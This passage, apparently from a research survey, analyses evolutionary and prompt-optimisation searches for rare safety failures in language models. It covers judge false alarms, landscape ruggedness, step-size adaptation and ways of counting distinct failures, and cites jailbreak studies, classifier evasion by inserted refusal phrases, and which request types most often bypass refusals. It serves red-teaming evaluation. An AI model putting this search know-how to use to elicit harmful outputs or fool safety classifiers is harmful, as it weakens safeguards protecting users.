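Here τ is the true spread between candidates and s is the standard error of the measurement. In the first round s was 5.0 percentage points and τ about 1.9, so b was 0.12 and a measured gain of 5.9% shrank to 1.6%. When prompts have equal standard errors, the formula doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't affect selection in CMA-ES. It is useful for comparing prompts with different numbers of samples and reporting a failure rate. Testers can also avoid the bias by measuring the winning prompt again with fresh samples.

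### Errors of the judge

Resampling the target model averages out its randomness but does not remove the judge's mistakes. If 1 output in 10,000 is a real failure and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless output in 1,000, about 10 of every 11 flagged outputs are false alarms. If similar prompts tend to produce the same false alarm, selection will favour those prompts, and the search will get better at producing outputs that the judge wrongly flags.

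*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked how often this happens. It ran five methods of eliciting harmful answers on four open models, kept outputs that one automated judge had flagged, and obtained human labels for 6,642 of them. By its counts, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper gives the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports fewer outputs at each higher level of harm, which fits the counts.

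They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs. Many of the accuracies were close to 50%. The judge from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests, and 58% on Gemma 27B's. Accuracy over all outputs would be much higher, because the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals from this subset. But accuracy on the harder cases is more relevant to a search, because a search selects flagged outputs.

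The errors can change which method appears to work. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate tried up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each request and looked for any flagged answer. After the researchers corrected for false alarms, it had the lowest rate. They also found that, among flagged outputs, human ratings of harm did not rise as the optimisation went on, though the number of flagged outputs might have.

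Judges can also make the opposite mistake. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) inserted short refusal phrases into harmful answers and found that this could make safety classifiers rate them harmless. A search guided by a classifier fooled this way would discard a real failure that began with an apology. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) showed that optimised text and long suffixes can be used to manipulate scores from language models acting as judges. A prompt search has less control because it affects the judge only through the target model's answers, but selection still favours prompts whose answers inflate the score.

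One remedy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is to collect several flagged outputs for each goal before declaring success. If 22% of flagged outputs are real failures and the errors are independent, five flagged outputs give a 71% chance that at least one is real, and ten give 92%. Errors on similar outputs are probably not independent, so the true chances are lower. Adding more judges helped little, because they often agreed on the wrong answer. For a small search, it is safest for people to read the flagged outputs during the run, while there is still budget left to correct the score.

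### Measuring ruggedness

Even an accurate, noise-free score may jump about from one prompt to the next. The standard measure is autocorrelation, the correlation between the scores of candidates a given distance apart. In the version that Verel and colleagues describe, the tester takes a random walk s₁, s₂, … through neighbouring candidates and calculates

ρ(k) = covariance of f(s_t) and f(s_{t+k}) / variance of f(s_t),

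where f is the fitness and k is the number of steps between two points. The correlation length, −1/ln ρ(1), summarises the result. If neighbours have a correlation of 0.9, it is 9.5 steps, and if they have a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.4. A longer correlation length means a smoother landscape.

The semivariogram, which comes from geostatistics, uses differences between scores instead. For all pairs of prompts about a distance d apart,

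γ(d) = average of (fᵢ − fⱼ)²/2.

On a smooth landscape γ is small for close pairs and rises until it levels off. Zhu and colleagues fit the curve

γ(d) = c₀ + c₁ × (1 − e^(−d/a)).

The constant c₀, the nugget, is the difference in score that remains between prompts almost no distance apart, mostly because of noise. The curve flattens at the sill, c₀ + c₁, and the range a sets how quickly it flattens. Apart from the noise, the correlation between scores at distance d is e^(−d/a), so it falls to 37% at d = a. Zhu and colleagues prefer this method to ordinary autocorrelation because prompts often form clusters with different average scores. Autocorrelation compares every score with one overall average, so such clusters can make its values misleading.

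Neither measure is enough on its own in a search for failures. If every score is zero, γ is zero at all distances, so a plateau looks perfectly smooth. Sampling noise makes the score look rougher than it is. Two prompts that each cause failures 10% of the time, sampled once each with a yes/no judge, contribute 0.09 to γ on average, even if the prompts are nearly identical. Averaging ten samples of each reduces this to 0.009.

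The result also depends on what counts as a neighbour. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied searches over computer programs and treated two programs as neighbours if a language model had written one from the other. Studies of prompts usually measure the distance between embeddings of whole prompts. If a search uses a language model to rewrite prompts, a prompt and its rewrite are neighbours by the first definition but may be far apart in embedding distance.

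### Two landscapes of task accuracy

In *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, Hintze (2025) measured autocorrelation for prompts that ask Llama 3.2 to find errors in short statements. The test set had 100 pairs of correct and faulty statements in ten categories, such as grammar, logic and physics. A second copy of the model compared each answer with the truth. Hintze measured the distance between prompts as the cosine distance between their sentence embeddings, which is 0 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 1 for unrelated ones.

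Hintze built two sets of prompts. The first had 1,024 prompts from a single template, one for every combination of the ten categories the model could be told to watch for. The second had 1,000 prompts from a novelty search, which repeatedly rewrote earlier prompts and kept those least like the rest. In the first set, the correlation between scores was highest for close prompts and fell steadily with distance. In the second, it was low at short distances, peaked near 0.3 and then fell again.

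Hintze used random walks to test how this affected a search. Each walk started from one of the 50 worst prompts in a set and at each step moved to a random prompt within a maximum distance, whether or not it was better. The walk ended after 50 steps, after ten steps without improvement, or when no prompt was within that distance. Hintze ran 100 walks from each starting prompt and averaged the best accuracy they found.

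| Set of prompts | Distances between prompts | Best accuracy with the shortest steps | Best accuracy with longer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.002 to 0.385 | 0.458 | 0.61, reached at a maximum step of 0.063 |
| Diversified | 0.102 to 1.225 | 0.086 | about 0.54, after a jump at 0.4 to 0.5 |

Hintze concludes that small changes cannot escape local optima in the diversified set, but the experiment does not establish this. The closest two prompts in that set are 0.102 apart, so no walk with a maximum step of 0.1 could move, and the recorded accuracy was that of the starting prompt. Most prompts must have been even further from their nearest neighbour, and the study does not report how many walks could move at each setting. Local optima could not have trapped the walks anyway, because the walks accepted worse prompts as readily as better ones. The low results may show only that the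 sample contained no small changes to try.

With the longest steps, a random walk can reach every prompt, so it amounts to random search over the set. In the template set, small steps did only as well as long ones. In the diversified set, long steps did better than shorter ones, but the walks with shorter steps may not have moved at all. Neither result shows local search outperforming random search.

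The peak at 0.3 is harder to dismiss, and it appeared in nearly all ten error categories. But a novelty search avoids close pairs, so the correlations at short distances are probably based on few pairs. The accuracies in this set also had several separate peaks, and Zhu and colleagues warn that clustered scores can distort this kind of estimate. The smoothness of the template set is easier to accept, and it suggests that a search over the blanks of a template encounters more gradual changes in score than one over free text.

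Zhu and colleagues fitted semivariograms to prompts from their optimisation runs on three tasks. In Formula, a model must turn descriptions of financial formulas into code. In AppWorld, an agent must do jobs in simulated apps, and in FiNER, a model must label financial terms correctly.

| Task | Prompts | Range a | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
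| AppWorld | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| FiNER | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

On FiNER, accuracy stayed correlated over almost four times the distance. Some of the longest FiNER prompts exceeded the embedding model's length limit, but leaving them out changed the correlation range only slightly, to 0.64. The ruggedness of a task did not predict which of the tested search methods did best on it.

The prompts in this analysis had all reached the top two at some point in a run. A good prompt ruined by a small change would never have entered the sample, so the real landscapes may be more rugged than they appear here. Close pairs were also often parent and offspring, which share most of their text. Each accuracy was an average over a whole training set, from 90 tasks for AppWorld to 1,000 for FiNER, which smooths the score considerably. To get the same smoothness for a failure rate, a tester would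 have to run at least 90 queries on each prompt, so a budget of 2,000 queries would cover at most 22 prompts.

### Measurements on safety scores

Both studies measured task accuracy, where a slightly worse prompt usually still produces many correct answers. Safety training tends to produce a sharper division between refusing and complying. Nobody appears to have published an autocorrelation or semivariogram for a safety score over prompts, but several experiments measured parts of the landscape.

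The most direct evidence of a plateau comes from Saglam and Kalogerias. They fed modified embeddings to the target model, used random perturbations to estimate how the moderation score would change, and moved the embeddings to lower it. On Llama 3.1 8B, 218 of 2,000 adversarial prompts initially produced flagged answers, and one step was typically enough to make the answers harmless. Eight perturbations per step were enough to estimate the direction. The search failed when they reversed it to look for harmful answers. They explain that the starting scores were low, so differences between perturbed prompts were mostly noise, and that most small changes to a refused prompt lead to another refusal.

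On this account, a search can leave a failure more easily than it can find one. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* (2025) describes a related pattern, averaged over 100 prompts. Small Gaussian perturbations of the embeddings affected prompts that bypass safety training more than benign ones. Saglam and Kalogerias mention the reversed search only briefly and give no figures for it, so a larger budget or larger steps might have succeeded. The slope they found would also be useless to a text search, because all their modified vectors still decoded to the original tokens.

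*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) worked with text instead, taking 65 prompts that GPT-4o had refused and 66 that GPT-4.1 had refused and rewording each one 25 times. The answers were classified by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the rewordings and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. GPT-4o refused all 25 rewordings for 72% of its original prompts, and GPT-4.1 did so for 68%, so the score around those prompts would have been completely flat for a search starting there.

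Failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every GPT-4o prompt had shared the same 4.4% chance of failure per rewording, 67% of the prompts would have had at least one failure, but only 28% did. Among those 28%, about one rewording in six failed. A search can exploit this by giving up quickly on prompts whose rewordings produce no failures and using its queries on the others. The type of content requested explained much more of the difference than the style of rewording. Requests for ransomware notes failed in 16% of rewordings on GPT-4o and 24% on GPT-4.1, while requests for malware code never did. A search that only rewords prompts may therefore stay on a type of content that rarely or never produces failures.

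Partially compliant answers, the intermediate results that could guide a search, were less common than full failures. GPT-4o gave 16 partially compliant answers and 55 fully compliant ones, and GPT-4.1 gave 28 and 59. The three categories could not separate the refusals from one another, though a finer score might have done so.

*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan, 2025) studied the same boundary using five paraphrases of each of 2,000 borderline but harmless requests. It found that models accepted some versions and refused others with the same meaning. Refusal rates ranged from 1.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B to 62% for Llama 2 13B. The paper's measures compare each refused prompt with the most similar accepted ones and leave out similar prompts that the model also refused, so they show that sharp changes exist but not how common they are among similar prompts.

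In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) arranged prompts on a 25 × 25 grid by how indirect the request was and how much authority it claimed. Two model judges scored the answers from 0 to 1. Llama 3 8B scored above 0.5 in 94% of the cells that the search filled, so its failures formed a plateau. GPT-OSS-20B scored above 0.5 in 64% of its filled cells, with high and low cells mixed together. GPT-5 Mini never scored above 0.50 and averaged 0.47.

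That last plateau may be partly an artefact of the score, which gives equal weight to the judges' yes/no votes and their average confidence. If both judges vote that an answer is safe, the score cannot exceed 0.5, whatever their confidence. The map also keeps only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell. This hides variation within cells and favours prompts that scored high by chance, so neighbouring cells can look more alike than neighbouring prompts are.

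A tester can measure how smooth the score is before starting a search. Scoring 100 prompts five times each takes 500 queries, a quarter of a 2,000-query budget, and gives 4,950 pairs for a semivariogram. The sample should include both unrelated prompts and small mutations of the same prompts, made with the operator that the search will use. Without the mutations, it will lack the short distances that matter most. The repeated scores show how much of γ is noise. If close pairs differ as much as distant ones, mutating a good prompt is no better than drawing a new one. If nearly all the scores are equal, the tester needs to change the score before trying a different search method.

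## What step-size adaptation does on text

An evolution strategy can tune its step size only if the scores show which steps worked, and in a search for rare failures they often don't. The step size therefore behaves differently on a plateau of harmless prompts, near a partly successful prompt, and in a search for an isolated failure with no partly successful prompts around it.

### Drift on a plateau

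If a strategy has one parent and 12 offspring, and every offspring scores zero, selection is random and each generation multiplies the step size by one random factor from the log-normal rule. After g generations, the logarithm of the step size has a standard deviation of τ√g. With 20 coordinates, the default τ is 1/√40 = 0.158, so the standard deviation after 100 generations is 1.58, which corresponds to a factor of about 5. In roughly a third of runs, the step size grows or shrinks by more than that. A search that started by changing one or two tokens per offspring could end up producing mostly duplicates if the step size shrinks, or prompts that keep little of their parents if it grows.

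This calculation assumes a single parent and purely random selection. The table extends it to other rules, again with 20 coordinates, 1,200 evaluations and the same score for every candidate. These figures come from the update formulas, not from experiments.

| Rule | Trend in the step size | Random spread (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-adaptation, one parent | None | Factor of 4.9 either way |
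| Self-adaptation, geometric mean of six parents | None | Factor of 1.9 either way |
| Self-adaptation, ordinary average of six parents | Grows 2.8-fold | Factor of 1.9 either way |
| Cumulative adaptation with CMA-ES defaults | None | Factor of 1.8 either way |
| One-fifth rule, (1 + 1) strategy | Shrinks about 17,000-fold | None |

Recombination averages six random factors, which cancels much of the drift in step size. Because it uses the arithmetic mean, it also makes log σ trend upward by about (τ²/2) × (1 − 1/μ) per generation. Under cumulative adaptation, random steps produce a path of the expected length on average, so the step size has no trend. Under the one-fifth rule, no step counts as a success, and if the rule multiplies σ by 0.85 after every 20 evaluations, it does so 60 times in a row.

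Under plus selection, the outcome depends on how the program treats ties. If an offspring has to beat its parent to replace it, the parent and its step size stay the same. If a tied offspring replaces its parent, the step size drifts as it does under comma selection.

Shrinking the step size σ is more harmful here than growing it. A very small σ uses the queries on near copies of a harmless prompt, whereas a very large one makes the search sample blindly from the encoding, which is a reasonable way to cross a plateau. It is therefore safer to hold σ constant or raise it until the scores begin to differ, as Duwe and colleagues did in their attack on image classifiers. The emergency rule in Hansen's sample code also raises σ, but so quickly that ten tied generations make it about 39 times larger.

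### Contraction around a partial success

Suppose a 20-word prompt has an intermediate score that depends on five of its words. An offspring with one word replaced at random keeps all five 75% of the time, compared with 1.6% for an offspring with ten words replaced. Selection therefore favours small steps even if no small step improves the score.

In a simple model of how the step size falls, offspring change k words on average and keep the gain with a probability of about e^(−k/4), and those that keep it tie. The typical k then falls by a fraction τ²k/4 per generation. With τ = 0.158, going from four edits to two takes about 40 generations, and from two to one another 80. At 12 offspring per generation, that is 480 and 960 queries. With one parent, random drift over the first 40 generations amounts to a factor of 2.7 either way, which is larger than the trend. A single run of 2,000 queries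 may therefore show no clear fall in step size, while a strategy that averages several parents should show it more reliably.

Shrinking the step size is useful if a series of small improvements leads from the partial success to a failure. If the score came from a refusal that quotes the harmful request, the search is narrowing around a prompt that doesn't lead to a failure.

A similar problem occurs in constrained optimisation. *Premature Convergence in Constrained Continuous Search Spaces* (Kramer, 2008) studies problems whose best solution lies on the edge of the permitted region. Few mutations succeed near that edge, and a self-adaptive search often stagnates there. A prompt that the target model only just accepts is in a comparable position, because many changes to it would bring back a refusal.

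### Isolated failures

For an isolated failure, the best step size depends on facts that can't be learned from earlier scores. Suppose a template has 20 blanks, with 20 possible words for each. The target model fails only if three particular blanks contain three particular words, and the current prompt has none of those words in place. If the other 17 blanks don't matter, the largest possible step is best, because redrawing every blank succeeds once in 8,000 attempts, while changing an average of three blanks succeeds once in 2 million.

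If the other 17 blanks also have to keep their current words, redrawing everything almost never works. The best choice is then to change three blanks on average, which succeeds once in 32 million attempts. Until the first hit, every prompt scores zero in both cases, so no rule for adapting the step size can distinguish the two cases. After a hit, a self-adapting strategy passes on the step size that produced it, but one hit is weak evidence that the size was right.

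### Rudolph's result on premature convergence

A step size that shrinks after every miss can prevent the search from ever reaching a failure. Rudolph (2001), in *Self-Adaptive Mutations May Lead to Premature Convergence*, proved this for a (1 + 1) strategy that enlarges its step size after an improvement and multiplies it by a constant below 1 after a miss. In the proof, the strategy is at a local optimum, with only worse points between it and a better region some distance away.

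Let p₁, p₂, … be the chances that successive mutations land in the better region. The chance of missing it forever is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

This product stays above zero if every p is below 1 and their sum is finite. The sum is finite here because the step size shrinks geometrically, which also reduces the chance of a long jump. The strategy can therefore stay stuck even with unlimited time, although it may also escape.

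For example, suppose the first mutation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a failure, this chance falls in proportion to σ, and the one-fifth rule multiplies σ by 0.85 after every 20 misses. An infinitely long run then has about a 12% chance of hitting the failure. With a fixed step size, the search would have a 12% chance after 133 queries and an 86% chance after 2,000. The example overstates the shrinking strategy's chances, because with Gaussian mutations the chance of a distant hit falls much faster than σ.

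The proof requires mutations with independent coordinates that share one distribution with a single peak at zero. This covers Gaussian mutations and Cauchy mutations, which produce far more long jumps. Rudolph extended the proof to the usual one-fifth rule and to several offspring per parent, all with plus selection. For comma selection, the paper offers only a conjecture that the same thing happens.

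A search with the one-fifth rule on a numerical encoding of prompts meets these conditions if nothing keeps σ from shrinking. A plateau of harmless prompts has the same effect as the local optimum in the proof, because only a strict improvement counts as a success. The proof doesn't cover CMA-ES or self-adaptation with comma selection. Their step sizes have no steady downward trend on a plateau, so the argument doesn't apply there. Near a partial success, selection does push their step sizes down, and the conjecture is more plausible.

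The result usually doesn't apply to searches that edit words either, since they always make at least one edit. If every number of edits and every replacement keeps some minimum probability, a search with plus selection will eventually reach any prompt. If the search always changes exactly one word, a prompt whose neighbours are all worse can trap it permanently. Even a search that would eventually reach a given prompt may need more queries than a tester has, for example if the tester is limited to 2,000.

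Glasmachers's later paper, *Global Convergence of the (1+1) Evolution Strategy to a Critical Point*, shows when the (1 + 1) strategy is certain to converge to a critical point and when it can stop prematurely. Even when the strategy converges, the critical point it reaches may not be near a failure.

Rudolph suggested two remedies. One makes the step size shrink more slowly after each miss, which guarantees an escape but makes local progress very slow. The other keeps the usual rule and adds one offspring per generation from a fixed, wide distribution. For prompts, the tester could draw one of every 12 offspring directly from the original source. That would take about 167 of 2,000 queries and guarantee some exploration regardless of σ.

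### Mutation rates that evolve with the candidate

A separate body of theory covers strings of bits. A mutation flips each of n bits with probability χ/n, so χ is the average number of flips, much like an average number of word edits. A self-adapting algorithm stores χ with each string and lets selection act on both.

Dang and Lehre (2016), in *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations*, were the first to prove when self-adaptation works. They also found that under (μ, λ) selection, if χ (the expected number of bits flipped per offspring) is fixed and exceeds ln(λ/μ) by any constant, the search takes exponential time on every function with a single optimum, provided it starts far from that optimum. An offspring keeps all its bits with a probability of about e^(−χ), and each parent has at most λ/μ offspring on average, so if χ is too high, good strings disappear faster than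 selection can copy them.

With six parents and 12 offspring, the limit is ln 2, or about 0.7 flips per offspring. If only five words in a 20-word prompt matter, about a quarter of random edits hit one of them, so the limit is four times higher, at about 2.8 edits. A search that regularly made more edits than that would tend to lose its partial successes.

Their algorithm gave each string one of two values of χ, and each offspring switched to the other value with a small probability. On LeadingOnes, a function that counts the ones at the start of a string before the first zero, it found the optimum in an expected O(nλ log λ + n²) evaluations. In an experiment with 200 bits, χ = 2 was more common in the population at first, and χ = 0.4 became more common once a tenth of the strings had about 60 leading ones. A lower χ is better later in the run because mutation can undo more correct bits.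 Each generation took 2,000 evaluations, so a tester with a budget of 2,000 queries could run only one generation.

They then added a trap by giving the string of all zeros a high score and starting the whole population there. A (μ + λ) strategy must flip many particular bits at once to escape. A comma-style population with a low fixed rate stays on the peak. With a high fixed rate, it loses its progress near the optimum. Choosing between the two rates at random also takes exponential time if the high rate is too high. Self-adaptation with a switching probability of 1 in 20 escaped efficiently. Some high-rate strings fell off the peak and began to climb, and low-rate strings took over later.

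This is the strongest theoretical case for self-adaptation in a discrete search, but it also depends on LeadingOnes rewarding each further correct bit once a string leaves the peak. A prompt that moves away from a partial success usually enters a region of refusals, where the score doesn't indicate which changes would help.

Doerr, Witt and Yang (2018) let the mutation rate vary over a wide range in *Runtime Analysis for Self-adaptive Mutation Rates*. Their algorithm creates λ offspring from one parent, multiplying or dividing the parent's rate by a constant F before mutating each one. On OneMax, which counts the correct bits in a string, the expected time is O(nλ/log λ + n log n) evaluations if λ is at least a sufficiently large multiple of ln n. No algorithm in a broad class of mutation-based methods with λ parallel evaluations can beat this by more than a constant factor. The proof uses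 F = 32, but they suspect that a smaller value would be more stable in practice, and they advise starting from the lowest rate.

Their analysis strengthens the case for comma selection. Plus selection can keep a good parent whose mutation rate is far too high, and the search can then take exponential time even on OneMax.

The algorithm also needs a rule for ties. Doerr, Witt and Yang select the tied offspring with the lower rate, while *Self-adaptation in non-Elitist Evolutionary Algorithms on Discrete Problems with Unknown Structure* (2020) selects the one with the higher rate. On a plateau, this choice alone determines how the rate changes. With 12 tied offspring, at least one has the lower rate in 99.98% of generations, so the first rule lowers the rate in almost every generation until it reaches its floor. The second rule raises it towards a ceiling at which half the bits flip.

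The limit on the mutation rate and the warning about plus selection carry over best to word edits, because they depend mainly on how many changes an offspring can survive. The running times don't carry over, because they rely on exact scores that reward individual correct changes, which a search for rare failures seldom has.

### Drawing the edit size at random

If the right step size can't be inferred from the scores, a search can use many sizes at once. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) studied this on jump functions, where fitness rises with the number of ones until the string is m bits short of the optimum. Every string between that point and the optimum has a low score, so a (1 + 1) algorithm at that point has to flip exactly the right m bits in a single mutation to reach the optimum.

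Flipping one bit on average takes about e × nᵐ evaluations. Flipping m on average is best and takes about (e/m)ᵐ × nᵐ, but an error of even a small constant factor in this rate slows the search by a factor exponential in m. Since a tester rarely knows m, the algorithm draws a new average number of flips α for each mutation, from 1 to n/2, with probability proportional to α^(−β). This distribution is heavy-tailed, so large values are uncommon but not negligible. The search then takes only about m^(β−0.5) times as many evaluations as it would with the best rate for that m.

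The table gives the expected number of mutations needed for the final jump, calculated from the formulas for a string of 20 bits with β = 1.5.

| Bits that must flip together | One flip on average | Best fixed rate | Heavy-tailed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 53 | 78 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 4,700 | 10,400 |
| 6 | 131 million | 202,000 | 1.1 million |

The heavy-tailed rate is about 50% slower when one flip is enough and more than 100 times faster when six are needed. In experiments with m = 8, Doerr, Le and colleagues found that it was at least 2,000 times faster than a rate of one flip on average, at every string length from 20 to 150.

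Even with these gains, long jumps take many attempts. According to *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), the (1 + 1) algorithm's running time still grows as nᵏ for a constant jump of k bits. Jumps are even harder in text, because a word has many possible replacements and a bit has only one. With 20 options for each word, including the current one, a jump of three words takes 19³, or 6,859, times as many attempts as the table gives. The choice of replacements then matters far more than their number.

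Varying the number of edits is still an easy precaution when searching over words or template blanks. The case for it is weaker with a numerical encoding that has hundreds of coordinates. Doerr, Le and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that long jumps in continuous spaces help only if they stay within a few dimensions that contain good solutions. Long jumps in other directions are very unlikely to land anywhere useful.

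A heavy-tailed mutation rate is not adaptive, because its distribution stays fixed during the run. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines it with a rule that raises the mutation strength when the search has gone too long without an improvement. The combination can outperform either method alone when several improving solutions lie at the same distance. The rule doesn't depend on differences between scores, so it also works on a plateau, where the one-fifth rule would lower the mutation strength.

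### Edit size in experiments on text

In *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models for the Efficient Evolution*, Yin, Kononova and colleagues (2024) applied heavy-tailed mutation rates to programs that a language model rewrites. They first asked the model to change between 2% and 40% of the code. GPT-3.5-turbo made large changes whatever the request, while GPT-4o came fairly close to the requested percentage, especially when the instructions were detailed. They then drew the percentage from a power law with β = 1.5 and report that this can speed up the search with GPT-4o.

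Shelar and Desell (2025) compared prompt mutations in detail in *ToxSearch*. They used a (μ + λ) search with 12 operators, ten that alter one prompt and two that combine a pair. Llama 3.1 8B was both the target model and the model that wrote the mutations, and Google's Perspective API scored each answer once for toxicity. They ran the search ten times from the same 100 questions, for 50 generations each. The table shows six of these operators, three that replace words and three that can rewrite the whole prompt.

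| Operator | Invalid prompts | Offspring reaching the top tier | Same, without invalid prompts and duplicates | Standard deviation of the score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 4.8% | 6.3% | 6.8% | 0.12 |
| Synonym | 12.6% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 0.12 |
| Masked-word replacement | 28.0% | 5.6% | 8.3% | 0.12 |
| Paraphrase | 40.2% | 3.0% | 5.1% | 0.13 |
| Change of style | 40.6% | 2.5% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
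| New prompt modelled on the ten best | 44.0% | 8.3% | 15.0% | 0.11 |

Shelar and Desell conclude that small word changes make the best use of a fixed budget. But much of their advantage over paraphrases and style changes arises because the model that writes the mutations often refused to rewrite a prompt or returned something unusable. If the search discards these failures before sending them to the target model, they use none of its queries. Among valid new prompts, those from the operator that imitates the ten best prompts were about twice as likely to reach the top tier as those from word changes. After correction for multiple comparisons, only one of the 66 pairs of operators differed significantly in how often their offspring reached that tier.

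The spread in the last column, which bears most directly on step size, was almost the same for replacing a word as for paraphrasing the whole prompt. If small edits had small effects, replacing a word should have changed the score much less. The number of changed words may be a poor measure of step size, or random variation between answers, each scored only once, may have hidden the difference. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't measure edit distance or resample unchanged prompts.

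The lack of resampling also makes the average change in score hard to interpret. With every operator, offspring scored lower than their parents on average, usually by 0.06 to 0.08. Because of the winner's curse, even an exact copy of a selected parent would probably have scored lower the second time. The average drop was 0.18 for the operator that imitates the ten best prompts, but its offspring were held to a stricter standard, the highest-scoring of the ten. The 437 distinct prompts that reached the top tier scored only between 0.28 and 0.60, so the results concern gradual increases in toxicity more than rare, severe failures.

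ToxSearch has no step size to adapt. Its operators stay the same during a run, and only the choice of parents responds to progress. Its search can still contract. Early versions with a fixed population size quickly converged on one topic and found no toxic answers. Shelar and Desell then let the population grow and kept every prompt whose score exceeded a small fraction of the best one.

*Beyond Magic Words* (Wan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to adapting a step size. Its method, TARE, looks for prompts that keep working when someone rephrases them. In each round it generates three paraphrases within a given radius, finds the one that performs worst, and revises the prompt to fix that weakness. The radius can shrink when progress stalls, but the published schedule never enlarges it. The radius is also not a measured distance, because a language model judges whether a paraphrase is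 close enough.

A second version, ATARE, changes some parts of the prompt more than others. A language model sorts the text into strict requirements, advice on method, and style, and the search changes the requirements least. This resembles giving each coordinate its own step size. Across 40 combinations of task, target model and supporting model, ATARE was more accurate than TARE in 24, less accurate in seven and equal in nine. On one task, which involves tracking shuffled objects, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 57.5% to 67.7%.

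These gains suggest that where a search edits a prompt can matter, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the radius during a run. The tasks were also reasoning problems, where most prompts get many answers right and a stall often means the prompt is already good. In a search for rare failures, a stall more often means all the scores are zero, so shrinking the radius in response would keep the search among near copies of a harmless prompt.

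## How many distinct failures the search finds

A search that narrows around one prompt can find hundreds of failures that are all versions of the same one. To check for this, a tester needs a rule for deciding when two failures are of different kinds. The number of kinds counted can depend as much on that rule as on the search.

### Ways of counting kinds

| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
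|---|---|---|
| Filled cells | The tester defines a grid, such as type of risk by style of request, and counts the cells that contain a prompt | Kinds outside the grid don't count, and a filled cell need not contain a failure |
| Clusters | A program groups prompts with similar embeddings and counts the groups | The count depends on the threshold for similarity |
| Average pairwise distance | A program averages the distances between all pairs of prompts | Rare kinds hardly affect it |
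| Judged types | A person or model assigns each output to a type | Labelling errors create false types |

The choice of grid can change which search ranks higher. Suppose one search finds failures in six types of risk, each with a single style of request, while another finds failures in two types of risk, each with five styles. The first search ranks higher, 6 to 2, if the grid lists only types of risk, but the second ranks higher, 10 to 6, if the grid also lists styles.

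The number of filled cells can also be a poor measure of failures. In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) used a grid of 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six ways of encoding the text and six ranges of prompt length. The search filled 36 cells (16.7%) across four target models. No prompt succeeded against one of these models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while every strategy succeeded against a coding model without safety training. To measure coverage of failures, a tester should count only the cells whose best prompt has caused a failure.

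Some grids describe what the tester did instead of how the model failed. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a grid of five kinds of misleading edit at five strengths to test models that grade the steps of a written solution. Filling all 25 cells would show that the search had tried every combination, but several combinations might exploit the same weakness. The paper cautions that such a grid does not cover all possible texts.

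Counting clusters of failing prompts doesn't require a fixed list of kinds, but it does require a similarity threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which search finds more kinds. Suppose one search finds ten failing prompts in a chain, each 0.08 from the next, and another finds ten in three tight groups that are far apart. If prompts within 0.05 of each other count as the same kind, the first search has found ten kinds and the second three. At a threshold of 0.10, the chain merges into one kind, while the second search still has three.

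Shelar and Desell measured this sensitivity on 3,139 prompts from five preliminary runs. Their leader rule puts a prompt in a group if it is close enough to the group's highest-scoring member. Their chain rule puts it in a group if it is close enough to at least one member, so two prompts in a group can be far apart if others connect them. They measured closeness either by the distance between embeddings or by entailment, meaning a second model's confidence that each prompt implies the other. The table shows the number of groups with at least two prompts.

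| Threshold | Embeddings, leader rule | Embeddings, chain rule | Entailment, chain rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 325 | 237 | 107 |
| 0.10 | 356 | 167 | 86 |
| 0.15 | 333 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.20 | 265 | 20 | 58 |
| 0.30 | 123 | 1 | 41 |

The same prompts can therefore count as one kind of failure or more than 300. Under the chain rule, embeddings give about twice as many groups as entailment at a threshold of 0.10 and about a third as many at 0.20. The two distances have different scales, so no single threshold makes them comparable.

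Average pairwise distance needs no threshold, but it mostly reflects how evenly the prompts are spread over the kinds. If prompts of the same kind are 0 apart and prompts of different kinds are 1 apart, the average over a large sample is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²),

where pᵢ is the share of prompts of kind i. Two equally common kinds give 0.50. A search that finds ten kinds, with 91% of its prompts in one and 1% in each of the others, gets only 0.17.

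In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations instead of attacks, the number of stored entries kept growing after about 100 evaluations, but the average distance changed little. This is probably because a language model admitted new entries by comparing them with their nearest neighbours, so many of them filled gaps in a region the collection already spanned.

Judging the outputs comes closest to counting kinds of failure, because differently worded prompts can produce the same harmful answer. But the count is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a search finds 500 failures of one type, and the judge mislabels 2% of them, scattering the errors over nine other types. On average, the results will include about six types that the search never found. Requiring several outputs of a type before counting it, or having a person read one output from each type, would remove most of these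 false types.

### Why one distribution ends in one region

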